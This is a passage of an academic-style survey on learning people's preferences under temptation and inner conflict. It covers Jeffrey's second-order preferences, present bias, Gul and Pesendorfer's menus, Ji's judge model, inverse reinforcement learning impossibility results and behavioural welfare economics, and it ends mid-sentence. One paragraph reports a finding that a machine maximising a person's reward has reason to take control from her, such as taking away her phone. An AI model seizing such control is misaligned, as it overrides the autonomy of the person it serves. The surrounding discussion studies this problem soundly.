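To act on any of these accounts, an assistant would need a mathematical representation of the user's conflict. A single utility function can't represent this conflict, because it only records whether the burger has a higher utility than the salad. Some decision theorists have built models in which people rank their own preferences. Others have divided a person into selves at different dates or into competing motives. This second approach has produced more testable predictions, including that people who expect temptation will pay to have fewer options.

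### Preferences among preferences

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions, which are statements that could be true or false, such as "I smoke tonight". His paper *Preference among Preferences*, in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), extends this to statements about preferences. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition, so a person can rank it too. Write $S$ for smoking, $A$ for abstaining and $\succ$ for "is preferred to". Jeffrey's heavy smoker then has two preferences:

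$$S \succ A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (A \succ S) \succ (S \succ A)$$

A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and still wish to have the opposite preference. These two preferences are consistent because the first compares acts and the second compares preferences. A single utility function can represent both, for example by assigning 3 to smoking, 2 to abstaining, 4 to preferring abstaining and 1 to preferring smoking. Jeffrey thus keeps a single scale but uses it to rank preferences as well as acts. Frankfurt's unwilling addict can be described the same way, as someone who prefers taking the drug to abstaining but wishes to have the opposite preference.

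But preferences usually lead to actions. If the smoker came to prefer abstaining, she would abstain, and according to the first line she likes that outcome less. So it seems that she should prefer the preference she already has. One explanation is that she values being someone who prefers abstaining, apart from anything it leads to. Another is that the first $\succ$ describes what drives her actions and the second describes what she judges best. The second explanation is more natural for an addict, but it brings back Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing, which the notation obscured by using one symbol for both.

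In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen doubted that one preference ordering could both explain a person's choices and measure her welfare. He wrote, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, that someone with no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". John Harsanyi had already given people two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen considered this progress but pointed out that it provides no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves.

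Suppose Alice is choosing among three dinners. For health, she would rank salad first, then pizza, then burger, and for taste she would reverse that order. When her son visits, she puts pizza first because they can share it. She might rank the health ordering highest, the sharing ordering next and the taste ordering last. An assistant could learn from this ranking of orderings, but not from a single ideal ordering, that if Alice isn't going to eat for her health tonight, she would still rather eat for company than for taste.

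Sen had applied the same device to the prisoner's dilemma in *Choice, Orderings, and Morality* (1974). In the dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if neither confessed. If both acted as though they wanted to stay silent if the other did, and each trusted the other, both would do better even by their original preferences. They therefore have a reason to rank a preference ordering they don't have above the one they do. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) looked for versions of the revealed-preference axioms that are compatible with Sen's criticism.

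It is still unclear how anyone would observe such rankings. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) explains the difficulty. Jeffrey's smoker chooses only between smoking and abstaining. While those options stay fixed, an observer can't tell whether the smoker wants to abstain or wants to be a person who chooses to abstain. To distinguish the two, the observer needs to see what happens when the set of options changes.

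### Plans that fall apart

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that a person who discounts the future will generally keep to her plans only if she discounts it at a constant rate. People don't seem to discount at a constant rate. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 today. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply continuously compounded annual discount rates of about 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone with these preferences might plan today to invest $20 next month for a return of $100 in a decade, then refuse when the month has passed.

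Economists including George Akerlof and David Laibson made this tractable by separating the present from everything after it. In the version that Laibson used in the 1990s, a person at time $t$ maximises

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\sum_{k\ge 1}\delta^k u_{t+k}$$

Here $u_t$ is her payoff at time $t$, and $\delta$ is a constant discount factor. A bias factor $\beta$ below 1 reduces the weight on all later periods by the same proportion. The resulting extra weight on immediate costs and benefits is called *present bias*.

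Suppose a task lowers a person's utility by 6 on the day she does it and raises it by 8 later, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. When she plans the task in advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the task is worth $0.5 \times (8-6) = 1$ and she decides to do it. On the day, the loss counts in full and the gain still counts half, so the task is worth $-6 + 4 = -2$ and she doesn't do it, even though she has learned nothing new and the loss and gain are still 6 and 8.

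What happens next depends on whether she knows this about herself. A *naive* person expects to carry out her plans. If the task stays available, each day she values doing it now at −2 and doing it tomorrow at 1, so she keeps putting it off. A *sophisticated* person predicts that she will refuse tomorrow, so she expects to get 0. She would accept a loss of up to 1 today for something that made her do the task tomorrow.

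A fine would work too. Suppose she signs a contract to pay 3 on the day if she skips the task. Skipping is then worth −3 and working is worth −2, so she works and never pays the fine. The naive person sees no reason to sign, because she expects to do the task anyway. Someone who only partly foresees the problem can do worse than either. If she thinks her $\beta$ is 0.7, she predicts that the task will feel like −0.4 on the day, so she concludes that a fine of 1 is enough. The task actually feels like −2, so she skips it and pays the fine as well. An assistant that offers such contracts therefore has to set the right fine, and the user's own estimate may be wrong.

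How much harm present bias does also depends on the task. Gravin and colleagues let the bias vary from day to day and write it as a factor that multiplies the perceived effort of working today, so a factor of 3 corresponds to a $\beta$ of one third. In one example, a student's homework takes twice as much effort each day he delays, because he forgets the lecture. Each day there is a two-in-three chance that he overestimates the effort of working today by a factor of 3. Otherwise he sees it correctly. On a biased day, the tripled effort of starting looks worse than tomorrow's doubled effort, so he waits. The chance that the homework is still unfinished shrinks by a third each day, but the effort doubles, so the expected effort grows exponentially with the time before the deadline.

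Delay makes some tasks harder, such as homework, but not all. For example, when a skier keeps renting skis even though buying them would be cheaper over the season, the price of skis doesn't rise while she delays. A mixture of biased and clear-headed days can then leave her total cost within a constant multiple of the best plan, however long the season is. A helper that can interrupt people only so often should therefore save its interruptions for tasks like the homework.

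### The price of resisting

In the present-bias model, a temptation that a person resists costs her nothing. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped this assumption in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They asked how people rank *menus*, the sets of options that they will later choose from. On the standard theory a menu is worth as much as its best item, so adding an option can never make it worse. Gul and Pesendorfer instead give a menu $A$ the value

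$$U(A) = \max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)] - \max_{y\in A} v(y)$$

The function $u$ gives the value the person sees in an option when she picks it in advance, with nothing else on the menu, and $v$ measures how tempting the option is. When the time comes to choose, she picks the option with the highest $u + v$. The subtracted term is the highest $v$ of any option on the menu, whether or not she chooses that option.

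Suppose a salad has $u=5$ and $v=0$, and a burger has $u=2$ and $v=2$. With both on the menu, $u+v$ is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger, so Alice eats the salad, and the menu is worth $5-2=3$. If the burger's $v$ rises to 4, its sum rises to 6, and she eats the burger.

| Menu | Value when the burger's $v$ is 2 | Value when the burger's $v$ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
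| {salad, burger} | 5 − 2 = 3 (she eats the salad) | 6 − 4 = 2 (she eats the burger) |
| {burger} | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

In the middle column, Alice eats the same salad from both menus, but the second menu is worth 2 less to her because she had to resist temptation. Her order history wouldn't show this loss. A delivery company that put a burger advert above the salad could make her worse off in the same way and still correctly report that the advert hadn't changed what she ate.

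The mixed menu is worth 5 minus the burger's $v$ until $v$ reaches 3. Above that, its value stays at 2 however tempting the burger gets, because she no longer resists and the formula subtracts only the effort of resisting. Self-control therefore takes the most effort just before she gives in.

Apart from the usual requirements of expected utility theory, the representation requires one axiom, *set betweenness*. If a person likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, then they must like the union of the two no more than $A$ and no less than $B$. Both columns satisfy this axiom. Someone who strictly prefers {salad} to {salad, burger} can't have the preferences that the standard theory describes, so menu choices are a better test of inner conflict than meal choices.

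### Valuing the choice itself

Ji uses menus to build a formal theory of second-order preferences. The theory divides a person into a chooser and a judge, who may also be two people, such as a child and a parent. The judge ranks pairs $(x, A)$, meaning "choosing $x$ when the menu was $A$". For Ji, preferring a preference means preferring to *behave* as if one held it. The theory therefore doesn't cover the wish to be rid of a desire, which a man may still have about his desire to kill after he has decided not to act on it.

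| Axiom | What it requires of the judge |
|---|---|
| 1. Preference for revealed preference | She cares what the chooser picked, and ignores how he ranks the rest |
| 2. No preference for indifference | She doesn't mind whether he strictly preferred his pick or merely had no objection to it |
| 3–5. Weak order, independence, continuity | She can rank all the pairs consistently, and mixing two of them with the same third pair by lottery doesn't reverse their order |
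| 6. Expected-utility ideality | When everything is on the menu, her ranking follows an ideal ranking of the options themselves |
| 7. Menu-independent ideality | The ideal ranking stays the same on smaller menus |
| 8. Relativity | For any two menus, some choice from one is exactly as good as some choice from the other |

The most important condition is Relativity, which rules out judging every choice from one menu to be better than every choice from another. A judge who did that would be ranking what was on the menus, and the chooser's preferences wouldn't matter. Ji's example is an investor who wants a partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The first is the better partner, even though the second took more money. Relativity also implies that all choices from one-item menus are equally good,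 since the chooser's preferences had no part in them.

Ji proves that the axioms hold if and only if the judge's ranking has the form

$$V(x,A) = w(x) - w(r(A))$$

Here $w$ measures the ideal ranking (Ji writes $v$, which would clash with the temptation values above), and $r(A)$ is a reference point that belongs to the menu. A one-item menu always scores zero. Ji interprets positive scores as pride and negative scores as guilt or disappointment.

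Alice's score for each choice depends on the reference point. Suppose her ideal values are 5 for salad and 2 for the burger. If she measures herself against the best option on the menu, which Ji calls pure paternalism, the salad scores 0 and the burger −3, so having a choice can only hurt her. If she measures herself against the worst option, which Ji calls pure libertarianism, the salad scores 3 and the burger 0. For cases between these two, Ji adds an axiom modelled on set betweenness and shows that the reference point must then equal the value Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the menu. With the milder burger that value is 3, so the salad scores 2 and the burger −1. With the more tempting burger it falls to 2, so the salad scores 3 and the burger 0. Alice is then prouder of resisting and forgives herself for giving in. This seems psychologically right, although it means that someone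 who expects little of herself will rarely feel that she has failed.

The theory predicts that people may remove an option that is best by both their ideal and their temptation, which ordinary models of temptation rule out. Suppose a player in a laboratory game can split money with a stranger 5 and 5, or take 6 and leave 4. His ideal is to maximise the stranger's share, and his temptation is to maximise his own. The fair split scores 1 because he gave something up. If a third option gives each of them 7, it is best by both standards, so choosing it takes no virtue and scores 0. A player who cared only about the act of choosing would remove this option in advance, and one who also cared a little about money might still remove it if the extra money were small enough. Ji suggests finding the extra amount at which players stop removing the option, which would measure how much money they would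 give up for pride.

That test is flawed, as Ji acknowledges, because a player who deletes the best option might feel responsible for leaving both people poorer. A second test would assign the menus, ask players how they feel about each possible choice, and estimate their welfare from both their choices and their reports, using a method that Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky developed in 2024. In a third, the stranger sees what several past players chose and from which menus, and picks one of them to divide the money for him. He should favour the player who passed up the selfish split for the fair one, and avoid the player who did the opposite. He should rank players who had only one option equally with the player who took 7 each, since none of them revealed whether they care about fairness.

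Ji proposes these experiments but doesn't run them. The third is the cleanest test of the axioms, because even a stranger who cares only about his own money has to rank other people's preferences. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about whether Alice wants to have different preferences. It would show that people judge choosers sensibly, but someone with no second-order preferences about himself could do that too. The first test is messier but more relevant to Alice's case.

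### What a wish for commitment shows

When a person pays to remove one of her own options and has no rival to impress or outmanoeuvre, she probably expects a conflict with herself. But people who don't try to restrict their options may still have such a conflict. A naive procrastinator never asks for a commitment contract because she doesn't foresee that she will procrastinate, yet she may need one most. An assistant that helped only people who asked to be bound would not help her.

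It can also be hard to tell which side of the conflict a commitment protects. Ji shows that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has a second reading, in which $u$ is what the person likes and $v$ is what she thinks she ought to choose. The numbers in the middle column also fit a case in which Alice simply likes salad, but her host has spent the afternoon cooking burgers and she thinks a decent guest would eat one. She takes the salad, feels guilty, and ends up with 3. She would rather have gone somewhere that served only salad, which would have given her 5. She assigns the three menus the same values as the dieter does. But the dieter removes the burger to protect the goal she endorses, while the guest removes it to escape hers. Ji cites an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) in which people similarly avoided an opportunity to be generous.

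Even when the commitment does defend against temptation, it is unclear why the earlier preference should win. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who plans to stream one episode during a coffee break but, when it ends, prefers to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she stops, and better still if she can stop without giving something up to commit herself in advance. But at the moment of choice, her own standards favour the second episode. If rationality means acting on one's preferences, we still have to settle which preferences count, and neither the streaming history nor a utility function can determine that.

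Economists who use the present-bias model often set $\beta$ to 1 when they measure welfare. The task is then worth $8-6=2$, so skipping it is a mistake. This convention is reasonable, but it is an ethical judgement that nothing in the model supports. $\beta$ describes how the person chooses, and calling a $\beta$ below 1 an error adds a claim about what is good for her.

The best argument for that claim is that the tempted view is isolated, which also favoured Ulysses's first order. If the task falls on Friday, she disagrees with her plan only on Friday, and if the task moved to Saturday, she would change her mind about Friday too. Nothing seems special about the day except that it is today.

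But the person who makes the plan on Monday doesn't have to do the work that day. People readily commit to effort that someone else will make, and a preference formed without facing the effort may deserve less weight than one formed while facing it. She would also get some pleasure from giving in to temptation. When the burger's $v$ is 4, $u + v$ at the table is 6 for the burger and 5 for the salad, and a helper that counts only $u$ gives that pleasure no weight. Frankfurt would also give it no weight if she had disowned the desire, but many people haven't disowned their desire for burgers.

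The long-run preference can also be the one a person doesn't identify with. Suppose a retired woman has saved compulsively all her life. She makes her plans calmly, years ahead, and they are always to save more. She also wishes she were someone who took her grandchildren to the sea without counting the cost. If she spends some of the money on a whim, an analysis that drops $\beta$ will classify the spending as a lapse. In Jeffrey's notation, she prefers saving to spending but would prefer to prefer spending, so the whim is the closest she has come to having the preferences she wants.

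For the task with an effort of 6 and a benefit of 8, the long-run view still looks like the right presumption, particularly if she has already experienced Friday and signs up again. Her own endorsement, given with the effort in mind, supports that presumption, and how far ahead she planned adds little. For the woman with the savings, the same presumption would mislead a helper, and a helper with only her bank records would never find out.

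## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal of a person's goals

A helper cannot deduce a person's goals from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for an observer who doesn't know how rational the person is. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Researchers in that field usually assume instead that people choose the best action, apart from random slips.

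### Planners and rewards

They split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what she wants. The *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality and irrationality, including her biases and her weakness of will. If her policy is $\pi$, a pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with her behaviour when

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The observer in the model already knows the person's policy $\pi$ and can predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

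The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. This is because, for any policy, there is a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives, and this planner can be paired with any reward function. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any goals unless the set of possible planners is restricted.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither a person's choices nor the ranking of outcomes, so it does no harm. A woman who always drives to work along the coast may like the view or may just want the shortest route, but an observer could find out which by watching her on other roads. The ambiguity from irrationality is worse because it can remain no matter how many situations the observer sees.

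### Fast food four nights in five

Suppose Alice orders fast food on four weeknights out of five and cooks on Wednesdays, when she gets home early. Each row of this table predicts exactly that week:

| Reading of Alice | Her reward function | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for every meal | Produces this week whatever the rewards are |
| Fully rational | 1 for the meal she has each night, 0 for the other | Picks the higher reward |
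| Anti-rational | −1 for the meal she has each night, 0 for the other | Picks the lower reward |
| Tempted cook | 1 for cooking, 0 for fast food | Picks the higher reward when she is home early, the lower when she is tired |
| Reluctant cook | −1 for cooking, 0 for fast food | Picks the lower reward when she is home early, the higher when she is tired |

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *degenerate* for pairs like the indifferent, fully rational and anti-rational readings. Most people would guess that Alice is a tempted cook. The reluctant cook is the same pair with both parts reversed, and she could also be a real person, someone who loves fast food and cooks only when she has the energy to feel guilty.

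The readings matter because an assistant would act on them. If Alice is a tempted cook, an assistant that assumed she was fully rational would get the wrong meal four nights in five. An assistant that assumed she was anti-rational would do the opposite of whatever she usually does and, by luck, be right four nights in five.

An assistant that has no information about the planner can't guarantee a small loss by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If the right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the worst loss in a week is 5. Tossing a coin every night limits the expected loss to 2.5, and no strategy can guarantee less.

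### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy, which covers everything she would ever do, is a million characters long. A program for any compatible pair must be nearly that long, because adding a few characters to apply the planner to the reward function would turn it into a program for the policy, which needs at least a million.

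The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum. The fully rational pair adds perhaps one line to the program for the policy, containing a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the highest reward. The anti-rational pair needs two more minus signs, and the indifferent pair needs a reward function that always returns zero.

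Two minus signs also turn the tempted cook into the reluctant cook, so those two readings have almost the same length. Any reading that an observer might find sensible can be reversed in the same way, so the observer can't use simplicity to distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible reading is longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to include how much each bias distorts each decision, and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to include a position on what is rational where people disagree. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim about length seems right, but the main conclusion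 doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible reading were the shortest of all, its reverse would be nearly as short.

The result depends on the programming language. The correct pair is the simplest in a language where the single character "0" stands for it, but whoever designs that language must already know the answer. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but a pair that uses the indifferent reading on some days and the fully rational one on others could still meet that requirement.

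### Normative assumptions

People regularly judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Three such assumptions are enough to settle Alice's case. If she wants the same kind of meal every night, she is neither fully rational nor anti-rational in the table's sense. If she wants anything, she is not indifferent. If tired people are more likely than rested people to act against their goals, she is probably a tempted cook rather than a reluctant one. These assumptions are uncontroversial, but they can't be inferred from her orders.

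Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are behaviour too. A complete policy includes what she would say to any question, and a planner can produce insincere answers just as it can produce fast-food orders. Treating "I wish I cooked more" as evidence that she wants to cook is another normative assumption, although few people would reject it.

Examining a person's brain would help an observer identify her goals only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with three kings and two tens, whose opponent can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. She stays in the game. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposites. Different programs would produce her choice in each case, so an observer who could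 read her program might be able to tell which goal she has. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so the observer would first have to know which part of the program represents her chance of winning.

Finding the right goals also doesn't settle what an assistant should do with them. A tempted cook left alone gets one good dinner a week by her own standards, and an assistant that took away her phone could give her five. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximises an irrational person's reward has a reason to take control from that person in this way. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet account for self-determination. An assistant would need a further normative assumption to value it.

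### Learning which influences a person disowns

Normative assumptions can come from the person herself. In the blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggests that a machine should start with a person's revealed preferences and correct them with a bias term. The person's higher-order preferences alone would determine that term, so an influence on her choices would count as a bias only if, at some level, she regards it as one.

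Armstrong sorts the corrections into two rough groups. *Unendorsed factors* are influences people would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. *Decision desiderata* are properties people want their decisions to have, such as consistency over time. Higher-order preferences can conflict with one another too. Most people would agree that adding an option they don't choose shouldn't change their choice among the others. But a dinner guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy violates this principle, because she would take a different slice if the largest one weren't there. He thinks a preference of a still higher order can excuse her.

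Whenever levels conflict, he gives priority to the higher one. This is his main normative assumption, and he is uneasy about it, because someone who wants to stop procrastinating may not want to lose the daydreaming that comes with it. In a harder case, Huckleberry Finn thinks that his sympathy for Jim is a weakness, so this method would classify the sympathy as a bias and remove it.

The machine also has to find out the person's higher-order preferences. Armstrong suggests that it use only data that it can't influence, such as the past year's behaviour, and estimate which higher-order preferences the person would have endorsed during that year if asked. But the choice of questions can shape the answers. Alice will probably say no if asked whether she wants her tiredness to decide what she eats, but yes if asked whether she wants to be someone who can relax after a long day. The machine could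 use either answer to classify her fast-food orders. A designer could reduce this influence by keeping the questions short and estimating how she would answer each one if it came first. Contradictory answers would remain, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

### Inferring temptation and mistakes together

A machine can learn much more if its designers give it a short list of the ways people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and time-inconsistent discounting together. An agent in the model usually picks the action with the highest expected utility, subject to Boltzmann noise. It may be wrong about the world, for instance about which restaurants are open. It may also discount a payoff that is $d$ steps away by the factor

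$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how steeply it discounts. Like the present-bias model, this makes plans fall apart.

The agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Each restaurant gives a reward on arrival and a second reward one step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards. Suppose the rewards are 8 and then −6 for a doughnut, and 2 and then 4 for a vegetarian café, with $k=1$. The café is six steps away, and the shortest route to it passes a doughnut shop after four steps.

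| Where the agent is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, taking the short route | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| At the start, taking an eight-step detour | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A naive agent sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the detour.

The model reverses this reasoning. It assigns prior probabilities to the agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate and amount of noise, and to whether she is naive or sophisticated, then updates them by Bayes' rule on the observed path. If she heads for the café but goes into the doughnut shop, the model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

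In another test, the agent ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as a random mistake. Detours are therefore useful evidence for an assistant. One walk around the block to avoid a burger bar might distinguish a dieter who gives in from someone who likes burgers, which more fast-food orders can't do.

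Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. They first showed 120 people some earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people rated temptation as the best explanation for the doughnut and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. Temptation became less popular when 71 people wrote their own explanations with no background and no information about what the agent knew. The agent who bought the doughnut may have preferred that branch or not known that a nearer one was open. The one who took the detour may have wanted noodles and found the noodle shop closed. The model and the judges agreed on the three most likely types of explanation for each path, but neither could single out one. Temptation did badly partly because it requires the coincidence that the café is good enough to set out for but not good enough to keep walking to.

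Fifty other people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café. That is close to the model's 59%, but the reported margin of error is 7 points, so an even split is also within range. The comparison is also slightly odd because it compares one model's degree of confidence with the share of people who gave an answer. The experiments do support the claim that people consider whether temptation or ignorance explains a choice, rather than just counting choices.

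Comparisons with human judges can't show that the judges were right, because the agents were simulated and couldn't be asked what they wanted. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human opinion. Their model also assumes that the agent's real preferences are the undiscounted ones, which is wrong for the retired woman who wishes she could save less.

### Counting only choices that agree

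Some economists avoid hidden preferences altogether. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that choices can guide a helper because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. They describe each decision by a set of options $X$ and an *ancillary condition* $d$. This is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as which option is the default. Let $C(X,d)$ be what the person picks. Option $x$ is then *unambiguously chosen* over $y$, written $x\,P^*y$, if

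$$y\notin C(X,d)\quad\text{for every }(X,d)\text{ in which both }x\text{ and }y\text{ are available}$$

In other words, $x$ is better than $y$ if the person never picks $y$ when she could have had $x$.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles, even when the choices do. Suppose someone picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, but picks $a$ when all three are available. Then the relation ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, but leaves $a$ and $c$ unranked because she has picked each of them when the other was available. The relation also never implies that she would have been better off with something else on the menu.

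A rule that calls one option better than another only when a person's choices consistently favour it ranks very little when those choices conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and could then sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. If one person behaved like both medians, the rule would rank any sum above $7.12 over the mug and the mug over any sum below $3.12, but it would not rank the mug against the sums in between.

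Alice's case is worse because, if the day of the week is an ancillary condition, neither cooking nor fast food ranks above the other. She chooses cooking on Wednesdays and fast food on other evenings. Even one home-cooked dinner in a hundred would be enough to leave the two unranked. An assistant could still rule out a frozen pie that she never chooses when cooking or fast food is available.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs than $P^*$, so an analyst can say more about Alice's dinners only by declaring that some of her choices don't count. Their framework allows this, because the analyst first selects which choices are relevant to welfare. When a person abandons a plan, an analyst could discard either the plan or the later choice. Bernheim and Rangel say that the analyst can't tell from the pattern of choices which one to discard,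 so they prefer to keep both and accept the ambiguity.

Deciding what counts as an ancillary condition also takes judgement. The approach treats hunger as part of the experience, so a burger when hungry and a burger when full are different options. If tiredness works the same way, Alice has no conflict, because fast food ranks above cooking when she is tired and below it when she isn't. An assistant would then have no reason to stop her from ordering. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the approach as having the advantage of requiring no unverifiable assumptions about a person's underlying objectives. That is true, but the analyst still has to decide which choices and conditions count, and in Alice's case those decisions determine the answer.

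### Is there a rational agent inside?

A more ambitious approach is to correct the conflicting choices. Many behavioural economists treat them as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without the mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. One of the main arguments they criticise is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's case for "nudges", small changes in how options appear. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off by their own standards. They say people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

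Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The shell produces the errors and the agent has the true preferences, but nobody explains how the agent comes to have them. In one of their examples, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of day when they choose seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't show whether a worker's inner agent wants the healthy snack, the unhealthy one, or neither.

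Better reasoning may not supply the answer either. Consider two pairs of gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. This violates expected utility theory, because each pair offers the same choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Choosing 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, would be consistent, and there is no reason in the theory to prefer either combination. A helper who knew only that the person had made an error would not know which choice to correct.

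Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are safe. If several companies sell the same electricity and a customer misreads a complicated tariff, it is reasonable to say that she wanted the cheaper one. The tariffs can be ranked by price whatever she thinks of them, but there is no similar way to rank a mug against money or an apple against a chocolate bar.

Defenders of purification usually reply that they never assumed an inner rational agent. Hausman commented on the paper, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Thoma (2020), however, considers the critique powerful. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification more constructively by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how people reason, and structural rationality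 concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences don't have to come from a hidden reasoner.

This removes the psychological objection, since a standard of coherence requires no psychological assumptions of its own. But it is less useful to a helper who has to act, because both consistent ways of choosing among the gambles are coherent, and so is a life with or without fast food. Coherence becomes useful when a person has other attitudes that favour one of the options, as Alice does if she has asked for help with her diet.

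The objection also applies to machine learning, because a planner and a reward function closely resemble a shell and an inner agent. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't identify the reward function. Infante and colleagues raise the further possibility that in some cases no true reward function exists. That seems likely for the snack but too pessimistic for Alice, who has views about her own dinners that a machine could at least try to learn.

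### Learning values with a structure

Some recent work tries to learn a person's *value system*, meaning the several things she cares about and how they fit together, and not just a single score for each outcome. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) splits the task in two. The machine first learns what each value means in a given setting from experts who compare examples on that value alone. It then infers from a particular person's behaviour how much weight she gives each value.

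In one example, a driver cares about efficiency and sustainability. The city centre route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight, the city centre totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower and she cares more about efficiency. The weights depend on the units in which the machine measures each value, so they need careful interpretation.

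Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone understands the values in the same way, that each value adds up step by step along a route, and that a person combines the values with fixed weights that are never negative. Their important normative assumption is that people choose rationally by their values, and that other factors only break ties. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network, where this assumption held because they had built the agents to satisfy it.

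The assumption that Alice is rational may not be true. Suppose a burger scores 4 for pleasure and 0 for health, and a salad scores 1 and 3. If she picks the burger, then under this method, her choice implies that she gives pleasure more weight than health. The method can't represent someone who gives health more weight and orders the burger anyway. Having names for her values makes the machine's conclusion easier to read, and she could correct it if she saw it, but the conclusion still comes from the assumption that she is rational.

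de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from a different problem. People care about many things that they never get a chance to show. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone could guess that he doesn't want one there. People can make such guesses, he argues, because most values serve other values. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

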